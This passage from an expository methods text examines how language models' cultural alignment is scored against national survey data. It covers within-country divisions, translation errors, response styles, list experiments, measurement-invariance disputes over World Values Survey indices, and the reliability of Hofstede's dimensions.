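Grouping people by region can also hide divisions within a country. If two ethnic groups with opposite views are spread evenly over a country, every region will have the same average as the nation, and the clusters will not show the division. Bert van Pinxteren (2019) made this objection in *National Culture and Africa Revisited* and repeated the test with ethnic and language groups. He used groups with at least 50 respondents in the 2014–15 round of the Afrobarometer, an African opinion survey. Of the 187 groups in 26 sub-Saharan countries,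 126 (67%) clustered with others from their own nation, compared with 91% of the regions.

The large and multilingual countries vary a great deal:

| Country | Groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 6 | Hausa, Yoruba, Edo and Idoma together; Igbo and Ibibio each apart |
| South Africa | 13 | eight together and four together, with one left over |
| Tanzania | 14 | spread over five clusters, the largest with six groups |
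| Uganda | 14 | spread over nine clusters, none with more than three groups |
| Zambia | 4 | all in different clusters |

All 12 Liberian groups, by contrast, clustered together, as did all five Namibian ones. Van Pinxteren also cites a study by Hofstede and others in which Brazil's states formed five regional clusters. A national baseline therefore summarizes some diverse countries reasonably well but hides major divisions in others, and one can't tell which from the number of languages a country has.

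Some of the extra scatter may not be cultural. An average of 50 people's answers is noisy, which alone would push some groups into the wrong cluster. The 32 Afrobarometer questions also deal largely with government, and one asks how well the president is doing. Kenya's Kikuyu formed their own cluster when the president was a Kikuyu, so party loyalty may partly explain why they differed from other groups.

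### Ten models and 50,116 Europeans

Most researchers compare a model with a country as a whole. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, instead calculated an alignment score for every one of the 50,116 respondents in the European Social Survey's 2023–24 round, which covered 29 European countries and Israel. They put questions on values and opinions to ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, 20 times each and in English, and took each model's most common answer. A person's score on a question is

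1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of answer options

and the alignment score is the average over all the questions that every model answered.

The researchers then tried to predict these scores from the respondents' country and 15 social characteristics, including education, income, occupation and religion. Country alone explained from 7.3% of the variation (for Mistral Large) to 27.8% (for Claude Opus 4.6). Country and social characteristics together explained from 27.8% (for DeepSeek V4) to 42.8% (for Claude Opus 4.7). More than half of the variation in every model's scores remained unexplained, though some of this is random error in people's answers.

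These percentages describe differences in alignment, so they can't be compared directly with the 1–7% for individual answers in Hofstede's data. Two people who disagree can have the same alignment score if their answers fall on opposite sides of the model's. A score averaged over dozens of questions also contains less random error than a single answer, so country can explain a larger share of its variation.

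Agreement with the models was highest in Sweden and lowest in Bulgaria, a gap of 0.090. The largest gap between social groups was 0.051, between Protestants and the Muslim and Eastern Orthodox respondents, while men and women differed by only 0.010. People with more education and more comfortable incomes also tended to agree more. An average for Sweden or Bulgaria does not show these differences between groups.

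Wightman and colleagues tested whether countries such as Sweden score higher simply because more of their people are educated or well off. They reweighted every country to have roughly the same social make-up. The standard deviation of the country averages fell only slightly, from 0.0249 to 0.0241 for GPT-5.5 and from 0.0315 to 0.0294 for Claude Opus 4.6. Country therefore still matters after allowing for the characteristics in the survey.

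But the importance of country depends on the questions. On the 21 questions about basic personal values, country explained much less for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models than on the full set, which also covers subjects such as gay rights, climate change and trust in institutions. This fits Fischer and Schwartz's finding that people in different countries have similar priorities. For Claude Opus 4.6, though, country still explained far more than the social characteristics did.

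### What a national average hides

Two countries can have the same average even when their people answer quite differently. In this made-up example, people rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 5, and the model always answers 3, the middle of the scale.

| Answer | Country X | Country Y | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 35% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| 3 | 40% | 10% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 10% | 0% |
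| 5 | 10% | 35% | 0% |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Standard deviation | 1.1 | 1.7 | 0 |

A score based on averages would rate the model as perfect for both countries. The model gives the most common answer in country X, but in country Y, which is deeply divided, it gives an answer that only a tenth of people chose. The total variation distance detects this mismatch, at 0.60 for X and 0.90 for Y. The fixation index between the two countries is 0.07, although η², the share of variance that lies between them, is zero.

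Scores based on the cultural map have this weakness because they use only a country's average position. With scoring like that in the European study, a model can even score better by staying in the middle. If people's answers are spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 10, a model that answers 5 gets an average score of 0.75, while one that answers 10 gets 0.55. The two models with the highest overall scores in that study, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, were also the two that tended to choose the midpoint. Wightman and colleagues found that how extreme people's answers were did not explain their main results but could account for some of the patterns in these two models.

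Real models give answers that are too uniform. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on World Values Survey questions for ten countries, nine of them at the edges of the cultural map. They measured the error in a country's average answer separately from the diversity of the answers, and found that the answers varied far too little when the prompt named the country. Describing individual respondents' values to the model made its averages more accurate and its answers more varied, but still much less varied than people's.

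A common remedy is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes a model's less likely answers more likely. This also tends to pull the average towards the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues correct for that by changing the probability p of each answer r to a new value proportional to

p^(1/T) × e^(βr)

A temperature T above 1 spreads the answers out, and β then tilts them up or down the scale until the average returns to its original value. Even when the temperature for each question was chosen using only the other questions, the spread came much closer to that of real people. Because the averages don't change, a benchmark that compares only averages would give the model the same score before and after the correction.

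When a model's answers vary too little within each country, nationality also seems to matter more than it does. Suppose people's answers have a total variance of 100 units, 5 of them between countries, and a model gets every country's average right but halves the standard deviation within each country. The variance within countries falls from 95 to about 24 units while the variance between them stays at 5, so the between-country share rises from 5% to 5/29, or about 17%.

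In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) used an American survey and the WVS to compare how much group membership explained the variation in answers from people and from four models that played survey respondents. On nearly every question, it explained too much of the variation in the models' answers. For example, Americans' political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers.

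The smaller differences in this study are less certain because small samples inflate η². Chen and colleagues estimated the human shares from the full surveys but had only about 100 simulated respondents per question. With 100 respondents in seven groups, η² would average about 6% even if the groups didn't differ at all. The inflation grows with the number of groups, so the results by country are weaker evidence than those by political views. A gap like the one for banks is far too large to be explained by sample size.

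The study also shows that a model can fit national results well and still predict individuals' answers poorly. When asked to state a probability for every WVS answer, three of the models came close to the overall human distribution, with an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.037 to 0.046. But they picked a given person's answer correctly only 27–28% of the time. Choosing the most common answer among people of the same country, age, sex, education and type of settlement was right about 39% of the time.

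### Smaller groups, fewer respondents

Models could instead be compared with smaller groups, such as rural women with a university degree. The members of such a group may be more alike than the nation as a whole, but the survey will have interviewed few of them. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-Align*, divided the people of 14 countries by sex, education, urban or rural residence, and marital status. Combining all four makes 16 groups, which would average 75 people each in a national sample of 1,200, and some would be much smaller. When training their model, they left out comparisons in which either group had fewer than ten respondents. Even with ten respondents, the standard error is 16 percentage points if their answers are evenly split.

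Every method tested had a lower average alignment score for groups defined by four characteristics than for groups defined by one. The models may actually be worse at representing narrow groups, but some of the drop could come from the higher noise floor of small groups.

A group's own result is a better guide to its views than the national result once its sampling error is smaller than the difference between the group and the nation. For an evenly split yes/no question, this happens when the effective number of respondents exceeds

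n = 0.25 / d²

where d is the difference. If the group is 10 percentage points from the national figure, 25 respondents are enough. A difference of 5 points requires 100, and one of 2 points requires 625, more than half of a typical national sample.

Researchers don't have to choose one result or the other. They can combine them, giving the group's own result a weight of

w = D² / (D² + SE²)

where D is the typical difference between groups and the nation, and SE is the standard error of the group's result. Suppose that groups typically differ from the nation by 5 points, the national figure is 50%, and 62% of a group of 50 people say yes. The group's standard error is about 7 points, so its weight is one third, and the combined estimate is 54%.

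Data from other countries can help too. In the European study, a model that let the effect of education or religion vary by country predicted alignment only slightly better than one that assumed the same effects everywhere. Researchers could so estimate these effects from all 50,116 respondents together, instead of from a few dozen people in each country. Extending this beyond Europe would be risky, because nobody has yet shown that education and religion go with the same differences in opinion there.

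## Do the same questions measure the same thing in every country?

Comparing countries on a survey question assumes that people everywhere understood the question and used the answer options in the same way. If they didn't, two countries with identical opinions can get different results, however large the samples are.

### Translation

In 2001, 99% of WVS respondents in Vietnam approved of "having the army rule". Five years later, about a third did. Charles Kurzman, a sociologist writing for Good Authority, traced the first figure to a Vietnamese questionnaire that asked about "the role of the military" instead. Other countries had similar problems:

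| Country | Earlier wording | Approval | Later wording | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, 2001 and 2006 | the role of the military | 99% | not found | about 33% |
| Iran, 2000 and 2007 | strong government | about 83% | military government | about 33% |
| Albania, 1998 and 2002 | having military rules | about 83% | having a military regime | about 13% |
| Indonesia, 2001 and 2006 | having clear rules concerning the armed forces | 96% | having rules concerning the armed forces | 95% |
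| Jordan, 2001 and 2007 | army rule | 59% | army rule | 74% |

Indonesia is the most worrying case because the translation mistake stayed in the questionnaire and the result looked like a stable opinion. In Jordan, support rose by 15 points even though the wording stayed the same, so a large change doesn't prove that a translation was wrong.

For wave 7, the World Values Survey supplied a master questionnaire in English, Arabic, Russian and Spanish. National teams translated it into the languages that met the 15% threshold, and each translation had to pass several checks before the interviews began. Mistakes can still spread between countries that share a language. The University of Michigan's Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines describe a case in which one country's translators wrote "healthy" for "wealthy" and translators in other countries copied the mistake.

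Checks probably catch mistakes like this more easily than they catch small differences in meaning. One WVS question mentions a society in which "ideas count more than money". The Polish and Russian questionnaires say "ideals", and the Chinese one uses a word closer to "spirit". A translator could defend each choice, but the answers may still not be comparable.

Sometimes a literal translation makes little sense locally. Rudnev (2016), in *"Church attendance" question in WVS-5*, checked how questionnaires in mainly Muslim countries had handled a question about attending religious services. Turkey's asked about attendance, Morocco's asked about praying as a Muslim, and Jordan's had a separate question for each. Someone who prays at home every day but seldom visits a mosque would look very religious in Morocco and hardly religious in Turkey. (Rudnev doesn't speak the languages and relied on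 machine translation, so some details may be wrong.)

Researchers who score a model usually give it the English question. If they had used the 2001 Vietnamese results as the baseline, a model that correctly estimated support for army rule at a third would have been off by 66 points. Giving the model the question as respondents heard it would avoid this, but the score would then reflect Vietnamese opinion about the role of the military rather than army rule.

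### Answering habits and interviewers

Suppose everyone in two countries agrees with a statement, but people in one habitually choose "strongly agree" and people in the other choose "agree". On a scale from 1 to 4, the averages are 4 and 3. *The Index of Emancipative Values* (Sokolov, 2018) uses a similar example to show how response habits can be mistaken for differences in opinion. The habit distorts the total variation distance even more than the average, because the two sets of answers don't overlap and the distance is therefore 1, the maximum. Merging the two "agree" options would reduce it to 0, but would also discard real differences in how strongly people feel.

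The habit of choosing extreme or neutral answers differs between countries. In *The Effect of Response Style on Self Reported Conscientiousness across 20 Countries*, people rated the same 30 invented characters from short descriptions, so differences in how often they chose these answers came from the raters. Correcting people's ratings of their own conscientiousness for these habits changed the countries' ranking.

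Translated answer labels may matter too, since the local phrase for "strongly agree" can be stronger or weaker than the English one. *Agreement Answer Scale Design for Multilingual Surveys* (Villar, 2009) compared original questionnaires with their translations in projects including the WVS, and found that the wording of the answer scales differed in some respects between languages and countries.

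Some people also tend to agree with whatever the interviewer reads out, a habit that seems more common in poorer and less individualistic countries. This could distort results on women's equality. The three WVS statements about university, jobs and political leaders all favour men, so agreeing with any of them counts as opposition to equality. A country where people agree readily will look less egalitarian than it is on all three, so averaging the questions doesn't remove the error.

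An interviewer's presence might also affect answers, although two surveys in China show little sign of this. When asked directly whether they trusted the central government, 92% of respondents said yes in face-to-face interviews in 2012–13, and about 90% did in an online survey in 2018. But the two surveys reached different kinds of people, and respondents may worry about online surveillance as much as about an interviewer.

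### Fear of answering frankly

In the 2018 WVS, 94.6% of Chinese respondents said they trusted the national government. Researchers use list experiments to find out how many people give such answers out of caution. Half of the respondents see a list of, say, three harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half do the same with a list that adds a sensitive statement, so nobody has to say directly that they agree with it. If the first group averages 1.5 and the second 2.2, about 70% of people agree with the sensitive statement.

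Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues ran list experiments in Russia between late 2020 and mid-2022 for *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (2023). Taken at face value, the results put Vladimir Putin's support 10 to 20 percentage points below the level in opinion polls. But the method itself can produce a gap. An article from PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study Russia and its neighbours, describes a check with the former Cuban leader Fidel Castro, whom Russians have no obvious reason to fear criticising. When asked directly, 60% expressed support for Castro, but the list experiment put his support nine points lower. If the method lowered Putin's figure by as much, fear would account for only 1 to 11 points of the gap. Frye and colleagues concluded that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested.

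Estimates for China vary even more. A list experiment in the WVS's 2012–13 survey found four percentage points more distrust of the central government than the direct question did. Later online experiments found gaps of roughly 14 to 28 points. The WVS gap may be too low, because people in face-to-face list experiments sometimes count the items on their fingers, which reveals their answers.

List experiments are also too imprecise to correct a baseline. If 1,200 people are split into two groups and the number of statements they agree with has a standard deviation of 0.9, the standard error of the estimate is

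0.9 × √(1/600 + 1/600) ≈ 0.052

which gives a margin of error of about 10 points, compared with at most 3 for a direct question. So nobody can say precisely what share of Chinese people trust their government. A model that answers 80% is nearly 15 points from the WVS result but might be closer to the truth.

If a score is meant to predict what people will tell an interviewer, the 94.6% is the right target, even if caution shaped their answers. It may well be the wrong target for testing whether a model shares people's real opinions.

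### Questions that some countries leave out

National teams sometimes drop questions, as the Myanmar team did with some it considered too sensitive. This can inflate a model's score. Suppose that in every country, a model's similarity to people's answers is 0.90 on ordinary questions and 0.60 on sensitive ones. Its average would be 0.84 in a country where the survey asked 80 ordinary and 20 sensitive questions, but 0.90 in a country where the team dropped the sensitive ones. The model would seem to fit the second country better only because that country's survey left out those questions.

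Researchers can restrict the comparison to questions asked everywhere, but this removes many of the subjects on which countries differ most. The cultural map is a harder case, because placing a country on it requires answers to all ten questions. Nguyen and Ahmad, for instance, left out countries with incomplete data. Filling each gap with the world average would keep these countries but pull them towards the middle. The size of this shift can be estimated if an axis is treated as the plain average of five standardised answers. If a country's missing answer were really 1.5 standard deviations below the world average, filling it in would move the country by 0.3 standard deviations.

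Changing the answer options has a similar but milder effect. When the Pew Research Center added "Don't know" to a question about Chinese entertainment, the share of Australians who rated it as average fell from 40% to 27%, while the other answers changed little. Dropping the "Don't know" answers afterwards doesn't restore the original result. If 13% chose that option, "average" would make up 27/87, or 31%, of the remaining answers. In this experiment, the new option generally made little difference to how countries compared with one another, so it matters more for a model's distance from one country than for the order of countries.

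### How several questions become one attitude

Many scores rely on an index built from several questions. Combining questions reduces random error, and it also lets researchers test whether the questions work in the same way in different countries. The usual model for one person's answer is

answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error

The attitude is an unobserved opinion that the questions have in common, such as tolerance of other people's private choices. The loading is how much the answer rises when the attitude rises by one unit, and the intercept is the expected answer from someone whose attitude is zero.

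Measurement invariance means that the same attitude produces the same expected answers in every country. Researchers distinguish three levels of it:

- Configural invariance requires the same structure. Every question that belongs to the attitude in one country also belongs to it in the others. If obedience in children has nothing to do with a wish for personal freedom in some country, an index that includes it measures something else there.
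- Metric invariance also requires the same loadings. If the loading is 0.8 in one country and 0.4 in another, the same two-unit difference in attitude between young and old people will appear as 1.6 points in the first and 0.8 in the second.
- Scalar invariance requires the same intercepts as well. Only then can researchers safely compare national averages.

To see why the intercepts matter, take a question about divorce with a ten-point scale and a loading of 0.8 in two countries. The average attitude is 5 in both, but the intercept is 1 in country A and 2 in country B, perhaps because the translation in country B sounds milder. Random errors average out, so the national results are

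A: 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 5

B: 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 6

People in country B look more tolerant by a whole point, although their attitudes are the same.

Researchers test for invariance by fitting the model to all the countries at once, first with separate loadings and intercepts for each country and then with equal ones. If requiring equal values makes the model fit much worse, invariance fails. A common measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), where values near 1 are good. Under one popular rule, a drop in CFI of more than 0.01 is a warning if other measures of fit also get worse.

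Passing the test doesn't rule out every error. If one country's answering habits raise its answers by the same amount on every question, and the loadings are equal, the increase will appear in the model as a real difference in attitude. A single question can't be tested this way, so researchers who use one on its own have to assume that it is comparable across countries.

### Tests of the World Values Survey indices

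Alemán and Woods (2016), in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey*, tested the cultural map's two dimensions, traditional versus secular and survival versus self-expression, on WVS data from 1981 to 2014. They found little evidence that either existed as a consistent attitude. They also tested two newer indices, one of secular values and one of emancipative values, by Christian Welzel, one of the map's creators. These did somewhat better but seemed comparable only among a small number of rich democracies.

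This is compatible with Tao and colleagues' analysis, in which the two axes explained 39% of the variation between people. A principal component analysis always produces axes, so finding them in the combined answers of a hundred countries doesn't show that answers to the ten questions correlate with each other within Jordan or Vietnam.

The test was incomplete. A model covering all 98 countries did not reach a solution, which is common with so many groups. For emancipative values, Alemán and Woods compared only four of Welzel's ten cultural zones, and three of those four contained only one country each.

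Sokolov fitted Welzel's model of emancipative values separately to each of the ten zones, using WVS data from 2010–2014 and giving every country equal weight. The index combines twelve questions in four groups: independence, imagination and obedience in children; the acceptability of divorce, abortion and homosexuality; three questions on women's equality; and the priority people give to free speech and to having a say in government and at work.

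The index failed even the configural test. In every zone, at least one question had a loading that was very low, negative or statistically indistinguishable from zero. To estimate the model, Sokolov had to remove the question about free speech in five zones and the question about men's priority for jobs in three Western zones.

Only the group on divorce, abortion and homosexuality, which Welzel calls "choice", had high loadings everywhere. Sokolov then tested whether its loadings and intercepts were equal across the zones. The CFI fell from 1.000 to 0.911 with equal loadings and to 0.557 with equal intercepts as well, so national averages failed the strict test badly. (The 1.000 is no achievement, as a model with one attitude and three questions always fits perfectly.)

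A more lenient test lets loadings and intercepts vary slightly between groups. "Choice" passed this test across the zones, and Sokolov concluded that it was also comparable across countries. The conclusion for countries looks a little optimistic, because the test allowed most loadings and intercepts to differ from the average by up to 0.44. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* cites later simulations suggesting that accurate country rankings may need a limit of about 0.14 to 0.20. The 1999–2004 wave passed even this lenient test only after Sokolov removed Algeria, Bangladesh, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.

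In several Muslim countries, whether people accepted divorce and abortion was a poor predictor of whether they accepted homosexuality. Sokolov attributes this to Islamic law, which permits divorce and abortion in some circumstances but treats homosexual acts as a crime. This is a real difference in how people think and not necessarily a fault in the survey, but the three answers combined don't measure the same attitude there as elsewhere.

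The practical effect was moderate. In three of the four most recent waves Sokolov examined, the plain national averages for "choice" correlated at 0.91 to 0.94 with averages adjusted for unequal loadings and intercepts. In the fourth, the correlation was 0.82. An alignment score that uses the plain averages would therefore put most countries in roughly the right order, but could easily swap countries with similar scores. These figures come from the best part of the index, and nobody can calculate them for the parts that failed the configural test.

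### The dispute over failed tests

Welzel and Ronald Inglehart, who founded the WVS, replied to Alemán and Woods in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016). They argued that their indices are formative, meaning the researcher defines the index by choosing its parts, and the parts needn't go together in people's minds. A country's emancipative values are then defined as its total over the twelve questions. In *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, a reply on Rudnev's blog, Welzel compared this to how medicine defines health. On this view, two countries can reach the same total with different combinations of answers and still count as equivalent if the totals have the same consequences.

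Welzel and Inglehart judge an index by how strongly it correlates with outside variables. They reported that their indices explained 60–80% of the variation in measures of economic development, cultural heritage and institutional performance across about 100 countries.

Rudnev objected in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* that a score of 0.5 on such an index could mean tolerance, an emphasis on children's independence, or a moderate amount of both. Sokolov added that, in Welzel and Inglehart's own theory, prosperity changes what individuals value, and those individuals then demand democracy. If the questions don't measure the same values in different countries, a correlation between national totals can't show that this happened.

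The second round began with Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Invariance?*. Their main argument was that invariance tests fail largely because of arithmetic. Survey scales have a top and a bottom, and when nearly everyone in a country is at one end, the answers have little room to vary together. Two yes/no questions show how strong this effect can be. If shares p and q of a population say yes, with p smaller than q, the highest correlation the answers can have is

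r = √[p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))]

An invariance test could fail even though the questions mean the same to both populations, because the correlation between answers depends partly on how many people accept each item. Suppose 50% of one population accept homosexuality, 60% accept divorce, and everybody who accepts homosexuality also accepts divorce. The correlation is 0.82. If 2% of another population accept homosexuality and 20% accept divorce, the correlation is only 0.29, even if everybody who accepts homosexuality again accepts divorce. Welzel and colleagues concluded that failed tests give little information about what people understand by the questions, and that the failures don't affect an index's links to other variables.

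Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, replied that methods for ordered answer categories deal with this problem. These methods assume that people answer "yes" when their underlying opinion passes a threshold, and they estimate the correlation between the underlying opinions. The reply is strong because Sokolov had used such a method and the index still failed, but it is weaker for populations where almost everyone gives the same answer. If only 2% of 1,200 people accept homosexuality, the estimate depends on 24 respondents.

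Meuleman and colleagues also objected that Welzel and colleagues had not adequately justified calling the indices formative. They pointed out that it is circular to validate an index by showing that it correlates with outside measures such as national wealth, since doing so already assumes that the index is comparable between countries.

In *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) agreed that relying on invariance tests alone can mislead, especially when the data violate the tests' assumptions. But they used simulations, earlier research on intelligence and answering habits, and the WVS "choice" questions to show that bias can also produce the links a theory predicts.

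For example, suppose that opinions about women's equality were unrelated to national wealth, but that the habit of agreeing had a correlation of −0.8 with wealth and varied between countries as much as the opinions did. Scores on the three statements about women would then have a correlation with wealth of 0.8/√2, or 0.57, entirely because of the habit. That would explain 32% of the variation, well short of Welzel and Inglehart's 60–80%. Bias of this size could inflate the links they found but could hardly account for them entirely.

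In *Against the Mainstream* (2023), Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert answered both groups by restating their case with a mathematical proof that differences between national averages on closed scales are enough to produce failed tests. They also repeated that these failures had not weakened the predictive power of emancipative values. The proof supports a narrower claim than the one in dispute, because it shows that a failed test needn't mean people understood the questions differently but can't show that they understood them in the same way.

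### Answer shares and map positions

Researchers who compare a model with a country's answer shares one question at a time don't need the questions to form an index, so the failed configural tests and the argument about formative indices don't affect the distance they calculate. But an unequal intercept still matters if they interpret that distance as a difference in values. If a mildly worded translation adds ten percentage points to the share of people who accept divorce, a model that shares the population's real attitude will be about ten points off. Researchers can look for such problems by reading the national questionnaire, but they can't test for them statistically with only one question.

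Placing a model on the cultural map assumes that the questions work the same way in every country. The calculation gives each question a single weight for all countries, and the straight-line distance treats a unit on the map as the same everywhere. If intercepts differ, so that people with the same values answer differently depending on their country, part of the distance comes from how the questions work. These errors may cancel out or add up across questions, and the two coordinates don't show which has happened. Alemán and Woods's results suggest that distances from rich democracies are easier to interpret than distances from Jordan or Ghana. GPT-4o is 4.10 units from Jordan and 0.20 from Finland. The distance from Jordan probably still reflects a large difference in answers, but it would be rash to read it as an exact measure of how much the values differ.

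A researcher could instead adopt Welzel's view and treat the map as a defined summary of ten answers. This view is coherent, and under it the distance legitimately describes how far apart two summaries are. But Welzel's main evidence for the indices doesn't apply to language models. He argues that different combinations of answers are interchangeable because countries with the same total have similar institutions and levels of development. A model has neither, so nobody knows whether a model and a country at the same point on the map share anything beyond the total. The safest way to find out is to compare their answers to the ten questions one by one.

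## Do scores for national culture, such as Hofstede's, hold up?

Like the cultural map, Hofstede's scores condense survey answers, but most of them come from the old survey of IBM employees. Other researchers have tried to reproduce his dimensions with better samples. Individualism has replicated fairly well, but masculinity and uncertainty avoidance mostly have not.

### From a staff survey to six dimensions

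IBM surveyed its employees around the world in 1967–1969 and again in 1971–1973, using a questionnaire that wasn't designed to compare nations. Hofstede, who worked for the company, noticed stable differences between countries in the answers to certain questions. He averaged the answers within each country, looked for questions whose averages rose and fell together, and built four dimensions from them: power distance, individualism, masculinity and uncertainty avoidance. He published the results for 40 countries in his 1980 book *Culture's Consequences*.

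Sample sizes were very uneven. IBM collected more than 100,000 questionnaires, but only 37 came from Pakistan in the first round and 70 in the second. In *Replicating and Extending Cross-National Value Studies* (2013), Hofstede reports that seven Arab countries, including Egypt and Saudi Arabia, had a combined 79 respondents in the first round and 62 in the second. He left them out of the 1980 book because the national samples were too small, but later merged them into a single "Arabic-speaking region", which researchers now use as a baseline for models.

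The other two dimensions came from different respondents. Long-term orientation developed from a survey of Chinese values that the psychologist Michael Bond and his colleagues published in 1987. Michael Minkov, Hofstede's later co-author, derived the indulgence scores from WVS questions about happiness, freedom and leisure. Indulgence and the WVS are therefore not independent tests of a model.

There is also more than one set of "Hofstede scores". The file on Hofstede's website, *Dimension data matrix* (2015), contains the scores from the 2010 edition of one of his books. The Culture Factor, the consultancy that now publishes country scores online, says in its *Frequently asked questions* that it has switched to a newer study, supervised by Minkov, for individualism. Two researchers could therefore test the same model against "Hofstede's individualism scores" and get different results because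 one used Hofstede's file and the other used the consultancy's website.

### How precise is a VSM score?

The power distance index in the 2013 version of the Values Survey Module (VSM) uses the average answers to four questions, each on a scale from 1 to 5:

- m02: how important it is to have a boss you can respect (1 = of utmost importance)
- m07: how important it is that your boss consults you (1 = of utmost importance)
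- m20: how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss (5 = always)
- m23: whether organisations should avoid giving anyone two bosses (1 = strongly agree)

The formula is

PDI = 35(m07 − m02) + 25(m20 − m23) + C

where C is the freely chosen constant. The index is high when people don't mind whether their boss consults them and say that subordinates are often afraid to disagree.

The large multipliers also magnify sampling error. The VSM manual recommends at least 50 respondents per country, according to Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 1 and answers to the four questions are independent of each other, the standard error of the index with 50 respondents is

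√[(35² + 35² + 25² + 25²) / 50] = √74 ≈ 8.6

points, on a scale where most countries score between 0 and 100. The 95% margin of error is 17 points for one country and 24 for the difference between two. (Some people rate everything as important, which lowers m02 and m07 together and partly cancels out. A correlation of 0.3 between those two answers would reduce the standard error to 7.7.)

In AFS-USA's *Hofstede's Dimension Values Around the World*, a table from a student exchange organisation, Norway, Finland, Germany, Costa Rica, Australia, the Netherlands and Canada all score between 31 and 39 on power distance. New surveys of 50 people per country couldn't reliably rank these seven, though they could easily distinguish Austria (11) from Malaysia (104). Detecting a gap of 10 points would take about 280 respondents per country.

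### McSweeney's objections and Hofstede's replies

In 2002, the management scholar Brendan McSweeney criticized Hofstede's work as a triumph of faith and a failure of analysis. Hofstede replied in *Dimensions do not exist* (2002) that he had already answered most of the objections.

McSweeney's best-known objection is that the employees of one company can't represent a nation. Hofstede answered that he had measured only the differences between nations, and that any set of equivalent groups can be used to measure those. IBM's staff were unusually well matched, because he compared people in the same occupations at the same employer. The comparison works if IBM hired the same sort of person everywhere. But in a poor country around 1970, an IBM engineer probably belonged to a much smaller and more privileged group than an IBM engineer in the United States. If engineers in one country scored 15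 points lower than their compatriots, while engineers in the other scored the same as their compatriots, the measured gap between the two nations would be wrong by 15 points, despite the matching.

Hofstede did have some evidence from outside IBM. While teaching at a business school in Lausanne in the early 1970s, he gave some of the same questions to 362 managers from about 30 countries, who worked for other organisations. The main differences between countries appeared again. These managers all answered in English, so translation can't have caused the differences. But the sample averaged only about 12 managers per country, all of whom attended an international business school, so it is weak evidence about the rest of the population.

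McSweeney also objected to inferring national culture from questionnaire averages. Hofstede replied that surveys shouldn't be the only way to study culture, and that this objection, if correct, would invalidate every cross-cultural survey, including those by his rivals. He was right that the objection is too broad, but other surveys' use of averages doesn't show that his questions measure what they are labeled as measuring.

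Hofstede defended the age of his data by arguing that the dimensions have roots going back centuries, and that he had kept only questions with stable results in both survey rounds. The rounds were about four years apart, so this stability is little help in judging how the scores have aged over fifty years. His better argument was that later replications showed no loss of validity, but a 2012 meta-analysis by Taras and colleagues partly contradicts this. Gerlach and Eriksson report that it found replications matched the original scores fairly closely, but less so over time. They add that studies that failed to match may have been less likely to get published.

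McSweeney also accused Hofstede of treating national culture as the only cause of what people do. Hofstede denied this and wrote that economic, political or institutional factors often explain behaviour better. He said that culture and its dimensions "don't exist" except as constructs, which researchers should drop once they stop being useful. McSweeney said Hofstede had been late to recognise that cultures vary within an organisation. Hofstede pointed to his study of 20 organisational units in Denmark and the Netherlands, which had found large differences in working practices but only small ones in values.

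Hofstede mainly complained that McSweeney had ignored the validation of the scores. His 1980 book listed about 90 significant correlations between the dimensions and other data, such as national income and spending on foreign aid, and the 2001 edition listed more than 400. But among 40 countries, any correlation above about 0.31 is statistically significant, and one in 20 tests of unrelated variables will reach significance by chance, so the count means little without knowing how many correlations researchers tried. Many national characteristics are also correlated with wealth. Still, chance alone is unlikely to explain hundreds of correlations, and the scores probably capture some real differences between countries. It is harder to show that they capture four or five separate differences, and Hofstede conceded that different replications confirm different dimensions.

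### Which dimensions survive?

Gerlach and Eriksson tested three of the VSM 2013 scales on 22,863 people in 57 countries in 2019–2020. They first checked whether the four questions in each scale go together across countries, using Cronbach's alpha. For k standardised questions with an average correlation of r,

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

and researchers usually want a value above 0.70, which for four questions requires an average correlation of about 0.37. The third column of the table works backwards from the published alphas to the average correlation.

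| Scale | Alpha | Average correlation between questions | Correlation with published scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Power distance | −0.71 | −0.12 | 0.17 |
| Indulgence | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

The power distance questions correlate negatively with each other on average, so a country that scores high on one tends, if anything, to score low on the others. Hofstede had dismissed a similar finding about the 1994 version by arguing that a scale whose country scores are valid must also be reliable. That defence doesn't work here, because the new scores barely correlate with the published ones.

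The new questions are a more likely cause of the failure than the samples. Only one of the four power distance questions, the one about having two bosses, resembles a question from the original IBM index, and it had the highest correlation with the published scores, at 0.54. About 79% of the respondents were students, but the same samples gave reasonable results on an index of how much people value autonomy, where the national averages had a correlation of 0.65 with those from the WVS. Sampling error can't explain the failure either, as 400 people per country give the power distance index a standard error of only 3 points.

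The original scales had much higher alphas, 0.84 for power distance and 0.77 for individualism. Gerlach and Eriksson suspect that this was partly an artefact, because Hofstede chose the questions after seeing the answers. Searching a long questionnaire for items that correlate across 40 countries will turn up some that do so by chance, and these will correlate less strongly in new data.

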